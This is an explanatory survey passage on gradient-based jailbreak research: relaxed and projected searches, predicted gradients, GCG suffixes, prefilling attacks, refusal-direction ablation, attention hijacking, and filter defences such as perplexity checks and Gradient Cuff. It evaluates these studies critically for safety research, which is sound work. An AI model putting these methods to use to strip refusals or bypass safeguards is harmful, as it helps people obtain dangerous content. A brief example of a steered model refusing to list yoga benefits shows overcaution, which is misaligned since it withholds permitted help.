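GBDA, one of the searches that did badly in 2023, already used relaxation. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) argued in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that relaxation could work if the search controlled the error from rounding.

The method allows only mixtures of tokens whose shares are all at least zero and add up to one. A gradient step can break both rules, so the result is projected, which means it is replaced with the nearest valid mixture. For example, if a step leaves three tokens with shares of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, projection subtracts 0.15 from each and replaces any negative result with zero, giving 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Projection therefore tends to leave fewer tokens in each slot, and a further correction discourages mixtures that are spread too evenly. In one example, the number of tokens in a typical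 slot fell from about 65,000 to about ten. The program also tests rounded versions as it runs and keeps the best, so the reported success rates are for real tokens.

The main benefit was speed. Geisler and colleagues estimate that discrete searches typically run the language model more than 100,000 times, and they found their method up to ten times faster than GCG at reaching the same result. With a minute of computing per request, it succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. With 100 requests, the difference between 87% and 83% could easily be chance, so these figures are better evidence that the method matches GCG's success rate than that it exceeds it.

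The comparison has other limits. Geisler and colleagues ran the new method on 25 requests at once and divided the total time by 25, so a single request run alone might take longer than the reported time. They tuned their method and GBDA on Vicuna using half of the requests. Tuning may matter a great deal, since GBDA succeeded on only 4% of behaviours when Zou and colleagues ran it on Vicuna. The success rates come from checking replies for refusal phrases, which tends to overstate success, and all the models were open-weight with about seven billion weights. Geisler and colleagues also note that the search sometimes ran for many steps without improving on its best rounded prompt, and that working prompts made of real tokens seem much harder to find than relaxed ones.

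### Searching for safer answers

The company running a model can also change embeddings, and it doesn't have to turn them back into text. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), Saglam and Kalogerias used this to search in the opposite direction, adjusting the embeddings of a user's prompt until the model's answer became less harmful, without changing the model's weights. They had earlier used much the same method to reduce profanity in models without safety training, in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026).

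The loss is a harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation service, which rates a text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, such as violence and self-harm. The method uses the highest of the 13. It cannot backpropagate through this outside service, so it estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the embeddings, generating an answer for each, and comparing the scores:

g = average of [ (Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ ] × U

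X stands for the prompt's embeddings, Φ for the harmfulness score of the resulting answer, U for a random direction and μ for the size of the change. In the word example, the first loss is 0.16 at z = 0. Raising z by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.09 and a gradient estimate of −0.7. Lowering z by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.25 and an estimate of −0.9. The two estimates average −0.8, which is the exact gradient.

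If the first answer scores below 0.1, the method doesn't change the prompt. Otherwise it takes a step against the estimated gradient and tries again, for up to ten rounds. A projection keeps the embeddings from turning too far from their original direction.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models on 2,000 harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks and 400 direct harmful requests. The table shows how many prompts led to an answer that the moderation service flagged as harmful, and the average search time on the disguised requests.

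| Model | Disguised requests flagged, before → after | Direct requests flagged, before → after | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 12.1 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 28.3 s |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 12.2 s |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 12.4 s |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 21.1 s |

The best of three other defences tested on Llama 3.1 still left 85 of the disguised requests flagged. Gemma 3, the smallest model, did worst, perhaps because its safety training was too limited for the search to find a safe answer nearby. In every case, the adjusted embeddings rounded to the user's original tokens, so the model gave a different answer to a prompt whose text had not changed.

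The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same moderation service guided the search and judged the result. Each search continued until the score fell below 0.1 or the rounds ran out, so low final scores were almost guaranteed wherever the search worked. Rando and colleagues warn more generally that a defence that resembles its judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge is wrong. Sending each answer to the moderation service and withholding any that it flagged would also have brought every count to zero, and would have been much simpler. The search is worth the extra computation only if its replacement answers are more useful than a refusal, which the reported scores do not measure. For the same reason, a test on 210 harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks could show that the answers did not become more harmful, but not that they stayed as helpful.

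The search adds considerable work, since each full round generates nine answers and sends all nine to the moderation service. The times in the table are for answers of at most 128 tokens on a machine with two professional graphics cards, so longer answers would probably take longer. Most prompts, however, need no search and require only one answer and one check.

In earlier experiments, Saglam and Kalogerias tried reversing their search to make answers more harmful, but this produced nothing meaningfully harmful. They suggest that safety training surrounds a typical prompt with a broad region in which the model keeps refusing. If every nearby answer is a refusal with a score close to zero, the differences between scores are only noise and can't guide the search. Schwinn and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact gradients of a different loss, the improbability of an agreeing answer,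 which can change even while the model is still refusing. Their success on other open-weight models suggests that the reversed search failed mainly because the search method was weak.

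## Predicting gradients instead of computing them

Most of the searches described so far run backpropagation at every step, and in a simple attack this can take up most of the time. Gradient prediction, the Spotify method, avoids this by estimating the input gradient from the forward pass. Ciosek and colleagues published it in May 2026 and revised their results that October. The estimates take little compute but are inaccurate, so the attack makes many more attempts per second, but usually a smaller share of them succeed.

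### What a backward pass costs

In a forward pass, a model turns a prompt into an output layer by layer. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it passes to the next layer. Backpropagation then adds a backward pass, from the loss to the input.

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every input number. The main exact alternative, forward-mode differentiation, needs a separate pass for each input number, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains, and a prompt's embeddings contain many thousands of numbers. Backpropagation is therefore the efficient way to get an exact gradient, but a full gradient still often takes four to five times as much computation as a forward pass alone, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). The program also needs extra memory to keep a record of the forward pass until the backward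 pass has used it, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes.

If computing a gradient takes as long as five forward passes, an attack that needs only a forward pass could run up to five times faster. The Spotify method ran almost twelve times faster on one model because it also stops the forward pass at an intermediate layer and takes the hidden state from there.

### A straight line from hidden state to gradient

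The prediction has the form

g ≈ Ah + b

where h is the hidden state and g is the input gradient. A is a table of numbers that multiplies h, and b is a list of numbers added to the result. A program works out A and b beforehand, using examples for which it has computed the exact gradients, and then applies them to new prompts.

The single-weight model from the first section, with a weight of 2 and a target output of 6, shows how this can work. If the hidden state is h = 2x, the loss is (h − 6)² and the gradient with respect to x is 4h − 24. At x = 1, the hidden state is 2 and the gradient is −16. At x = 2, they are 4 and −8. A program given only these two cases could fit a straight line to them, with A = 4 and b = −24, and then use it to get the exact gradient for any other x without backpropagation.

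The prediction fails if the hidden state leaves out something the gradient depends on. Suppose instead that h = x² and the loss is (h − 4)². The gradient with respect to x is 4x(x² − 4), which is −12 at x = 1 and +12 at x = −1. But h is 1 in both cases, so any formula that uses only h gives the same prediction for both. If the two inputs are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is zero, which gives no direction for changing either input.

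The idea of predicting gradients comes from work on training. In ordinary training, a program cannot update a layer's weights until it has finished the forward pass, computed the loss and sent the gradients back. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) introduced a way to avoid this wait by estimating a layer's gradient from its output. *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (2017) reported that networks trained this way behaved much like networks trained by backpropagation, although they divided the computation between their layers very differently. Ciosek and colleagues apply the idea to the input gradient.

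### What the theory proves

Ciosek and colleagues prove that a straight-line prediction is the best possible in an idealised network. They assume the network is infinitely wide, so its hidden states and gradients jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many variables) over its random starting weights. They also assume an embedding built from sines and cosines, which gives the hidden states and gradients the same averages and spread at every input.

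Under these assumptions, the average gradient for a given hidden state is exactly Ah + b, with the same A and b for every input. No other formula based on h has a smaller mean squared error. When h and g are single numbers, the formulas are those of an ordinary regression line:

A = Cov(g, h) / Var(h)

b = (average of g) − A × (average of h)

Var(h) measures how much the hidden state varies, and Cov(g, h) measures how far the gradient varies along with it.

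The proof is about the average gradient, and a particular network's gradient can be far from it, as in the example with h = x². The prediction is exact only if the hidden state fully determines the gradient. The average is also over many networks with different random starting weights, whereas an attacker has one trained network and many prompts. Ciosek and colleagues add that training on fixed data can break the condition that makes A and b the same for every input.

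A weaker result applies to real models. For any distribution of prompts with finite variance, regression gives the most accurate prediction of the form Ah + b. That prediction may still be very poor, and a nonlinear formula might do better. Ciosek and colleagues present the sine-cosine embedding as an illustration and do not claim that real language models satisfy their assumptions, so the case for using the method on real models depends on experiments.

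### Twelve times the attempts, half the success rate

The experiments used the open-weight models Llama-2-7B (2023), Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025). The requests came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections for testing jailbreaks, and automatic judges scored the answers. In the first set of tests, the program made small changes to each prompt's embeddings. Ciosek and colleagues left out requests that a model answered without an attack.

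The paper's main measure is successful attacks per second, the number of attempts per second multiplied by the success rate. Its best-known result is for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, on Qwen3-4B with HarmBench. With exact gradients, the program made 5.1 attempts per second and 12.6% succeeded, or 0.65 successes per second. With predicted gradients, it made 60.5 attempts per second and 6.8% succeeded, or 4.11 successes per second. This is 6.3 times as many, which the paper reports as a 532% increase.

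| Model (HarmBench, one step) | Success rate: exact → predicted | Successes per second: exact → predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% → 6.8% | 0.65 → 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% → 11.6% | about 1.5 → 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% → 15.4% | 1.37 → 7.28 |

The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. For Qwen3-4B, the 95% confidence interval is 0.47 to 0.85 successes per second with exact gradients and 2.54 to 5.88 with predicted ones.

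The results on JailbreakBench were much worse. Ciosek and colleagues tried six attacks on 50 requests for each model, and with predicted gradients all six failed on every request to Qwen3-4B and Llama 2. With exact gradients, the strongest attack succeeded on 30% of the requests to Qwen3-4B and 26% of those to Llama 2. On Qwen2.5-3B, predicted gradients lowered the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 22% to 4%, but raised it from 8% to 22% for a similar attack that steps along the gradient itself instead of using only the signs. The sixfold gain in speed was therefore shown on only one of the two benchmarks.

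*AttackBench* (2025) warns that new attacks often seem to beat older ones because researchers compare them under different conditions and with different amounts of computation. Here the two versions ran on the same models and requests, which avoids part of the problem. However, Ciosek and colleagues chose most settings based on the predicted version's successes per second on a separate set of prompts. Settings chosen for the exact version might have improved its results.

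### Why more steps help less

Extra steps of projected gradient descent greatly increased the success rate when the gradients were exact, but had little effect when they were predicted. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench, with the fast gradient sign method as the one-step attack.

| Steps | Exact gradients | Predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 7.5% |
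| 5 | 59.9% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 18.7% |

Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors compound. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so a step in a poor direction gives the next prediction a worse starting point. They did not test this explanation separately.

Another possibility is that the predictions change too little from one step to the next. If each number in an embedding may move by at most 0.05, ten steps of 0.01 in the same direction reach the limit after five and end where a single step of 0.05 would have. Extra steps help only if the direction changes. This would fit the results for Llama 2, where attacks using predicted gradients succeeded on 15.4% of requests with either one step or ten, while attacks using exact gradients went from 18.6% to 49.3%.

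The predictions are only loosely related to the real gradients. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B with HarmBench, 61% of the predicted entries had the right sign, compared with about 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.39. A very small step in the predicted direction therefore improves the attack's score about 39% as much as a step of the same size along the exact gradient.

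Even so, the predicted version succeeded on more requests in that test, 12.6% compared with 6.1%. A predictor fitted on JailbreakBench requests was less accurate still, with a similarity of 0.33, and succeeded on 20.7%. Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to success here. The attack's step may be too large for an exact gradient to be very useful. A prediction based on many prompts may average out some of the local detail and so stay useful over a longer distance, but the experiments do not settle this.

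Predicted gradients cause less trouble in training, where a program can correct their errors. *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025) uses the same predictor in two terms whose errors cancel on average, so an out-of-date predictor makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. This correction requires some exact gradients, and an attack that computed them would lose part of the time it had saved. Ciosek and colleagues tried mixing exact and predicted gradients. With Llama 2 and JailbreakBench, a mixture with a weight of 10% on the exact gradient matched the 6% success rate of exact gradients alone, while predicted gradients alone never succeeded. But 6% is only three requests out of 50, and the mixture still needs the full backward pass.

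### Predicted gradients in GCG

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, so it can tolerate a bad prediction better. The prediction does harm only when it keeps the useful replacements off the shortlist. In the earlier example with four words, the gradient at word A was −2 and the program ranked C first, B second and D last. A predicted gradient of −0.3 would be wrong by a factor of nearly seven but give the same ranking. The program would then compute the true losses and choose B, as before.

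Ciosek and colleagues replaced the exact gradients in GCG with predicted ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged. As a baseline, they paired each request with one string of random tokens, without any search.

| Model and benchmark | Random string | GCG, exact | GCG, predicted | Successes per second: exact → predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% | 0.08 → 0.18 |
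| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 0.10 → 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The two versions of GCG had similar success rates, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The version that predicts gradients had 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second wherever the attack worked at all. The gain is smaller than in the embedding tests because GCG still has to run the model forwards to test each shortlisted replacement, and predicting the gradient doesn't speed that up.

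Both versions of GCG mostly failed against Qwen3-4B. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 5.0% of requests with exact gradients and 4.4% with predicted ones. On JailbreakBench, both versions and the random strings scored 0%.

The random strings show that GCG does not succeed merely because any gibberish would work, but they cannot show how much the predicted gradients contribute, because GCG also tests its candidates against the true loss and the random baseline does not. A fairer comparison would draw the shortlist at random and keep the tests. If that version did as well as GCG, the predictions would be adding little. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline does not make this comparison.

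Some of the successes may not have needed an attack. Unlike the embedding tests, the GCG tests on HarmBench used all 320 requests, including 40 that Llama 2 had answered without any changes. On Llama 2, random strings succeeded on 26 requests, exact GCG on 55 and predicted GCG on 62. If answers were judged the same way in both sets of tests, GCG's effect on Llama 2 was fairly small. Its effect on Qwen2.5-3B was large, since that model had answered only 26 unmodified requests and each version of GCG succeeded on about 160.

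### Who benefits from a faster, less reliable attack

The reported speeds leave out the time needed to fit the predictor. Ciosek and colleagues measured this time for one attack on Qwen2.5-3B as between 159 and 260 seconds. Using predicted gradients then saved about an eighth of a second per example, so the attack had to be run on between 1,280 and 2,113 examples to make up the fitting time. HarmBench has only 320 test requests, so computing the exact gradients would have been quicker for a single run of this attack on it.

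A predictor is also specific to one model, one layer, one attack objective and one kind of request. A developer who updates the model may have to fit a new predictor and reach the break-even point again. The JailbreakBench predictor also worked on HarmBench, which suggests that a predictor can sometimes be used on different requests, but Ciosek and colleagues tested this with only one model and one attack.

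Successes per second is a useful measure only if there is an endless supply of requests. Most tests have a fixed list. At the rates reported for Qwen3-4B on HarmBench, 300 requests would give roughly these results:

| Attack | Time to change the embeddings | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step, predicted gradients | 5 seconds | 20 |
| One step, exact gradients | 1 minute | 38 |
| Ten steps, exact gradients | 10 minutes | 107 |

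The ten-minute attack is the best of these for testing whether a model is safe. The five-second attack would miss most of the requests on which the model can fail, and rerunning it would not help much because it makes the same change to the same prompt each time.

The speeds also leave out the time the model takes to write its answers and the judge takes to score them, so the sixfold gain applies only to the search. On Qwen3-4B, predicted gradients need about 15 attempts for each success and exact gradients about 8. If writing and scoring an answer took one second, each success would take about 15 seconds with predicted gradients and 9.5 with exact ones. Predicted gradients are faster overall only if each answer takes less than about a fifth of a second. Processing many answers at once lowers the time for each.

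The method therefore suits someone who needs very many altered inputs for one model and does not have to check each one. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, is the closest fit. But it continually changes the model's weights, so the predictor would go out of date, and Ciosek and colleagues did not test how often a developer would have to refit it. A developer could avoid refitting by attacking a fixed copy of the model and training on the results, but the weakness of the attack would still limit the defence.

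An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request has little reason to use predicted gradients on embeddings. Ten exact steps on Qwen3-4B take about two seconds and are five times as likely to work as one predicted step. Prediction also still requires white-box access, since the program has to read the model's hidden states and compute exact gradients to fit the predictor. According to the paper's ethics statement, attacks that need less compute can help people bypass safeguards. The GCG version is more likely to do this than the embedding version, because it produces text that someone could type and loses little or no reliability.

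## What optimised strings do inside a model

A gradient search finds a string that lowers the loss but does not show why the model responds to that string. One common explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a string that alters the opening is enough to defeat it. Another is that refusal depends on a particular pattern in the model's hidden states, which the string suppresses.

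Much of the evidence is correlational, so a pattern that accompanies successful jailbreaks may not help cause them. Interventions are more informative. If researchers change the pattern directly and this changes whether the model complies or refuses, the pattern can affect that behaviour.

### Structure in apparent gibberish

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find strings that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna write particular sentences. (James Zou is not the Zou of the GCG paper.) The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and the harmful strings in AdvBench. The smaller Llama 2 model reproduced 55% of the harmful strings exactly, compared with 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines and 20% of the email sentences.

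Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not extend to such unusual inputs. However, the harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences were also the most predictable targets, and predictable text was easier to obtain. Fewer than 3% of searches succeeded when the target was a random series of tokens. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of safety training, although it gives no sign that harmful text had extra protection.

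The model predicted the optimised strings about as poorly as random tokens, but the strings did have some order. The researchers measured this by how uncertain each token is when the one before it is known. This uncertainty was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for optimised ones and 12.06 for ordinary prompts, which puts the optimised strings about a fifth of the way from random to ordinary text. The hidden states of the optimised strings also formed a cluster separate from those of random and ordinary prompts.

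Some tokens seem to work as hints about the source of the text. Strings optimised for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", although the word never appeared in those sentences. About a tenth of the tokens in a typical string came from its target sentence, but strings with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful.

The strings were also fragile. Changing or removing a single token made more than 70% of the working strings fail, and removing the punctuation disrupted 97%. The effect therefore depends on the combination of tokens, not just a few trigger words. These figures are for exact matches, so jailbreaks may survive small changes more often.

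### Safety training on the opening tokens

Suppose a harmful answer has four tokens, and before safety training each has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is about 66%. If safety training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls to about 0.07%. But if something else supplies the first token, the model still completes the answer 73% of the time. If training instead lowered all four probabilities to 0.2, the model would produce the whole answer 0.16% of the time and would complete it 0.8% of the time when the first token was supplied.

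Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real safety training mostly resembles the first case. They compared chat models with their base models on the same harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less later.

They also wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, a technique called prefilling. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. The rate fell to 2.1% when its answers began with the most effective of five refusal openings. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has only learned to continue text can therefore look safe if its answer starts with a refusal, because refusals in ordinary writing are rarely followed by help.

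Harmful openings had the reverse effect on a model with safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally answered almost none of the requests, but it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of them when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. This explains why GCG aims for an opening that agrees to the request, and why the model often goes on to answer it.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer. People who write example answers do not naturally start to help and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that already opens with refusals produces few harmful openings to penalise.

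To test the explanation, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. This is the success rate of each attack before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

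The extra training almost eliminated the effect of a supplied opening, but GCG still succeeded on more than 18% of requests. If GCG suffixes worked only by obtaining an agreeing opening, GCG should have failed too. A suffix may continue to affect the model after the opening. Alternatively, the new examples, which contained ordinary requests, may not have taught the model to recover when the prompt also contained gibberish.

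A later result is also consistent with the idea that depth matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard safety training with training in stages. In three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole answer and improved resistance to supplied openings. But the two methods differ in more than depth, so the comparison cannot establish that depth caused the improvement.

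After shallow training, a model evidently still has information about harm beyond the opening of its answer, but this information does not reliably make it stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer. The hidden state at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer the further the answer had gone. The hidden states of the answer's own tokens were much less informative.

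### Refusal as a direction

A model has a hidden state for each token at each layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for a pattern in these states linked to refusal by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is a list of numbers called the refusal direction.

With hidden states of only two numbers, suppose that the averages are (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of this direction in a hidden state x is r · x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A program can remove it with the formula

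x′ = x − (r · x)r

For a hidden state of (7, 1), the amount is 5, so the program subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (4, −3). That state contains none of the refusal direction, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The program can also add (3, 4) to the harmless average, which gives the harmful average.

Arditi and colleagues tried both interventions on 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction greatly reduced these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. These changes show that the direction can control refusal, which could not be concluded from a difference between two averages alone.

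However, removing the direction did not always end refusals. On another set of requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat without the direction gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time, but only 22.6% when it also received its standard instructions, so something else was still supporting refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 groups of requests. Some groups contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that lacked necessary information or asked for something the model could not do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Yet adding any of the directions increased refusals by a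 similar amount, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

Removing the safety direction was more selective. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues also broke the hidden states into smaller features and found some that many kinds of refusal shared and others specific to one kind. Adding a direction can thus change several parts of the mechanism at once, so a successful intervention does not prove that the model normally relies on that direction alone.

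*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two other findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal, and reported that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This would explain why earlier research cited by Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm.

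Models may also represent refusal in more than one place. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports indirect evidence that Llama-2-7B-Chat represents it across many layers and token positions. The evidence comes from that model alone.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

If every jailbreak suppressed refusal in the same way, a program that had learned to recognise this from some jailbreaks should recognise it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. GCG was one of the methods, but many of the others used instructions written by people. (Those figures multiply to 10,500, so the other 300 attempts may be the unmodified requests.)

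Researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, on five open-weight models to predict from each model's hidden state at the end of the prompt whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in the data had succeeded, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On new attempts that used methods from the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The hidden state therefore contained information about the outcome before the model began its response.

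Accuracy fell when the researchers left one method out of the training data and tested the probe on it. The average was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Results were better for Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training.

A probe could do well on familiar methods by recognising the method and learning how often it works, but this would not help with an unfamiliar method. In an earlier version of the study, Kirch, Field and Casper (2024) found that the hidden states of Gemma-7B clustered by method. The most successful method worked 83% of the time, compared with 10% for GCG and a median of 4%.

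Kirch and colleagues then used the probes to change the models' hidden states, moving them in the direction a probe associated with success or failure while limiting the damage to the models' general abilities. Without an intervention, the five models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests.

| Probe used | Compliance after a push towards success | Compliance after a push towards failure |
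|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |

Both kinds of probe had picked up something that affected behaviour, but neither reliably predicted whether unfamiliar methods would succeed. In the earlier study of Gemma-7B, the better predictor gave less control over behaviour. The linear probe was 93% accurate and the neural network 87%, but pushing the hidden states towards success raised the success rate from 17% to only 26% with the linear probe, compared with 74% with the neural network.

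Kirch and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear features, which no single direction can capture. But some of the nonlinear intervention's advantage may come from its more flexible search. It repeatedly followed a gradient to adjust each hidden state, while the linear intervention added the same list of numbers everywhere. The researchers also accept that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not detect.

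### How a suffix reaches the refusal mechanism

A suffix can influence the model's reply only by changing the hidden states of later tokens. It does this through attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head divides 100% of its attention among the earlier tokens, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for the request.

Arditi and colleagues saw this in a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They gave it 128 harmful requests without a suffix, with an optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction remained strong with the random suffixes, so extra text alone did not weaken it, but with the optimised suffix it fell to about the level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. But the experiment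 used one suffix and one model, and it did not test whether restoring attention to the request would restore the refusal.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran more direct tests in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. In 1,000 successful attempts, they then blocked the suffix's influence on different parts of the text. Blocking its influence on the template tokens, the markers that software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply, consistently made the attack fail. Blocking its direct influence on other parts made it fail only occasionally.

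This could simply mean that the suffix needs those tokens to produce an agreeing opening. To check, the researchers supplied the opening themselves and blocked the same route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix was doing more than producing the opening. This may also be why GCG kept some of its success against the model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings.

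Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. If attention adds a total of Y to its hidden state, and c is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

(c · Y) / (Y · Y)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 4/16, or 25%. On this measure, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the influence of the other kinds of added text the researchers tested. In some layers, nearly all of the total came from the suffix. The model can still answer the request, because the tokens it writes afterwards can draw on the request directly.

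Suffixes with more influence also tended to work on more requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, and the strongest on between 20% and 60%, although each was optimised for only one. A suffix that outweighs the request depends less on the request's wording, which would explain why one suffix can work on so many. This relationship is a correlation, but an intervention supports it, since reducing the suffix's influence at least halved the attack's success.

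The same route also gives the best available explanation of why some suffixes fail. In some of the GCG attempts, the model agreed and then refused, so an agreeing opening does not guarantee that a suffix will succeed. The refusal direction can distinguish compliance from refusal, but it does not explain why only some suffixes suppress it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the explanation on 300 pairs of attempts, each with one success and one failure on the same request. In the failed attempt, they replaced the values that attention had delivered to the template tokens with those from the successful one, and left the prompt unchanged. Most of the failures became successes. Extending the replacement a few tokens into the answer helped slightly more, and going further added little. Many suffixes therefore seem to fail because they do not change the template tokens in the right way. However, the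 replacement values also include information from the request and the rest of the prompt, so the test does not isolate the suffix's effect.

The blocking and transplanting experiments used only one model, with about two billion weights. The explanation also may not apply to other kinds of jailbreak. Hand-written instructions that press the model to cooperate influenced the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes did, so any that succeed probably work by a different mechanism.

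## Defences and safety training tested by gradient search

Developers can defend against optimised strings by adding a filter for suspicious prompts or by training the model to resist such strings. Either defence can also refuse harmless requests. A filter that rejected every prompt would stop every jailbreak, so a defence's detection rate means little without its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses.

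Researchers test these defences with the kind of search that the defences are meant to stop. A successful search shows that the defence has a weakness, but a search may fail either because the defence is strong or because the search itself is weak.

### Filters for improbable text

Cherepanova and Zou found that a language model predicts optimised strings about as poorly as random tokens. A perplexity filter uses this to recognise them. It runs the prompt through a language model and computes

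perplexity = exp( −average of log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 0.01%, it is 10,000. The filter rejects prompts above a chosen threshold.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) tested such a filter against six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, in *Gradient Cuff*. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreaks with no defence and 40.1% with the filter. The gain of 17 percentage points is about a sixth of the jailbreaks, as would be expected if the filter stopped nearly all the GCG prompts and none of the others. They likewise describe the filter as good at detecting GCG but poor with fluent jailbreaks.

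The filter had little effect on ordinary users. With it, Vicuna scored 48.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters several copies of each prompt and combines the answers, also refused few harmless requests, but Vicuna scored only 30.3% with it. A defence can therefore have a low false refusal rate and still make the model's answers worse.

### Gradient Cuff

Hu and colleagues propose a different defence, Gradient Cuff, which tests how easily a model's decision to answer can change. It generates ten responses to a prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals.

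If the prompt passes, the program makes small random changes to its embeddings, generates ten more answers for each change, and estimates the gradient of f from the differences. Backpropagation would not work here, because the program makes a yes-or-no decision about whether each answer is a refusal. Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt if the estimated gradient is too large. Saglam and Kalogerias estimate gradients of harmfulness scores in much the same way.

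The second check relies on the observation that f changes more steeply around harmful prompts than around harmless ones, which is consistent with the fragility of optimised strings.

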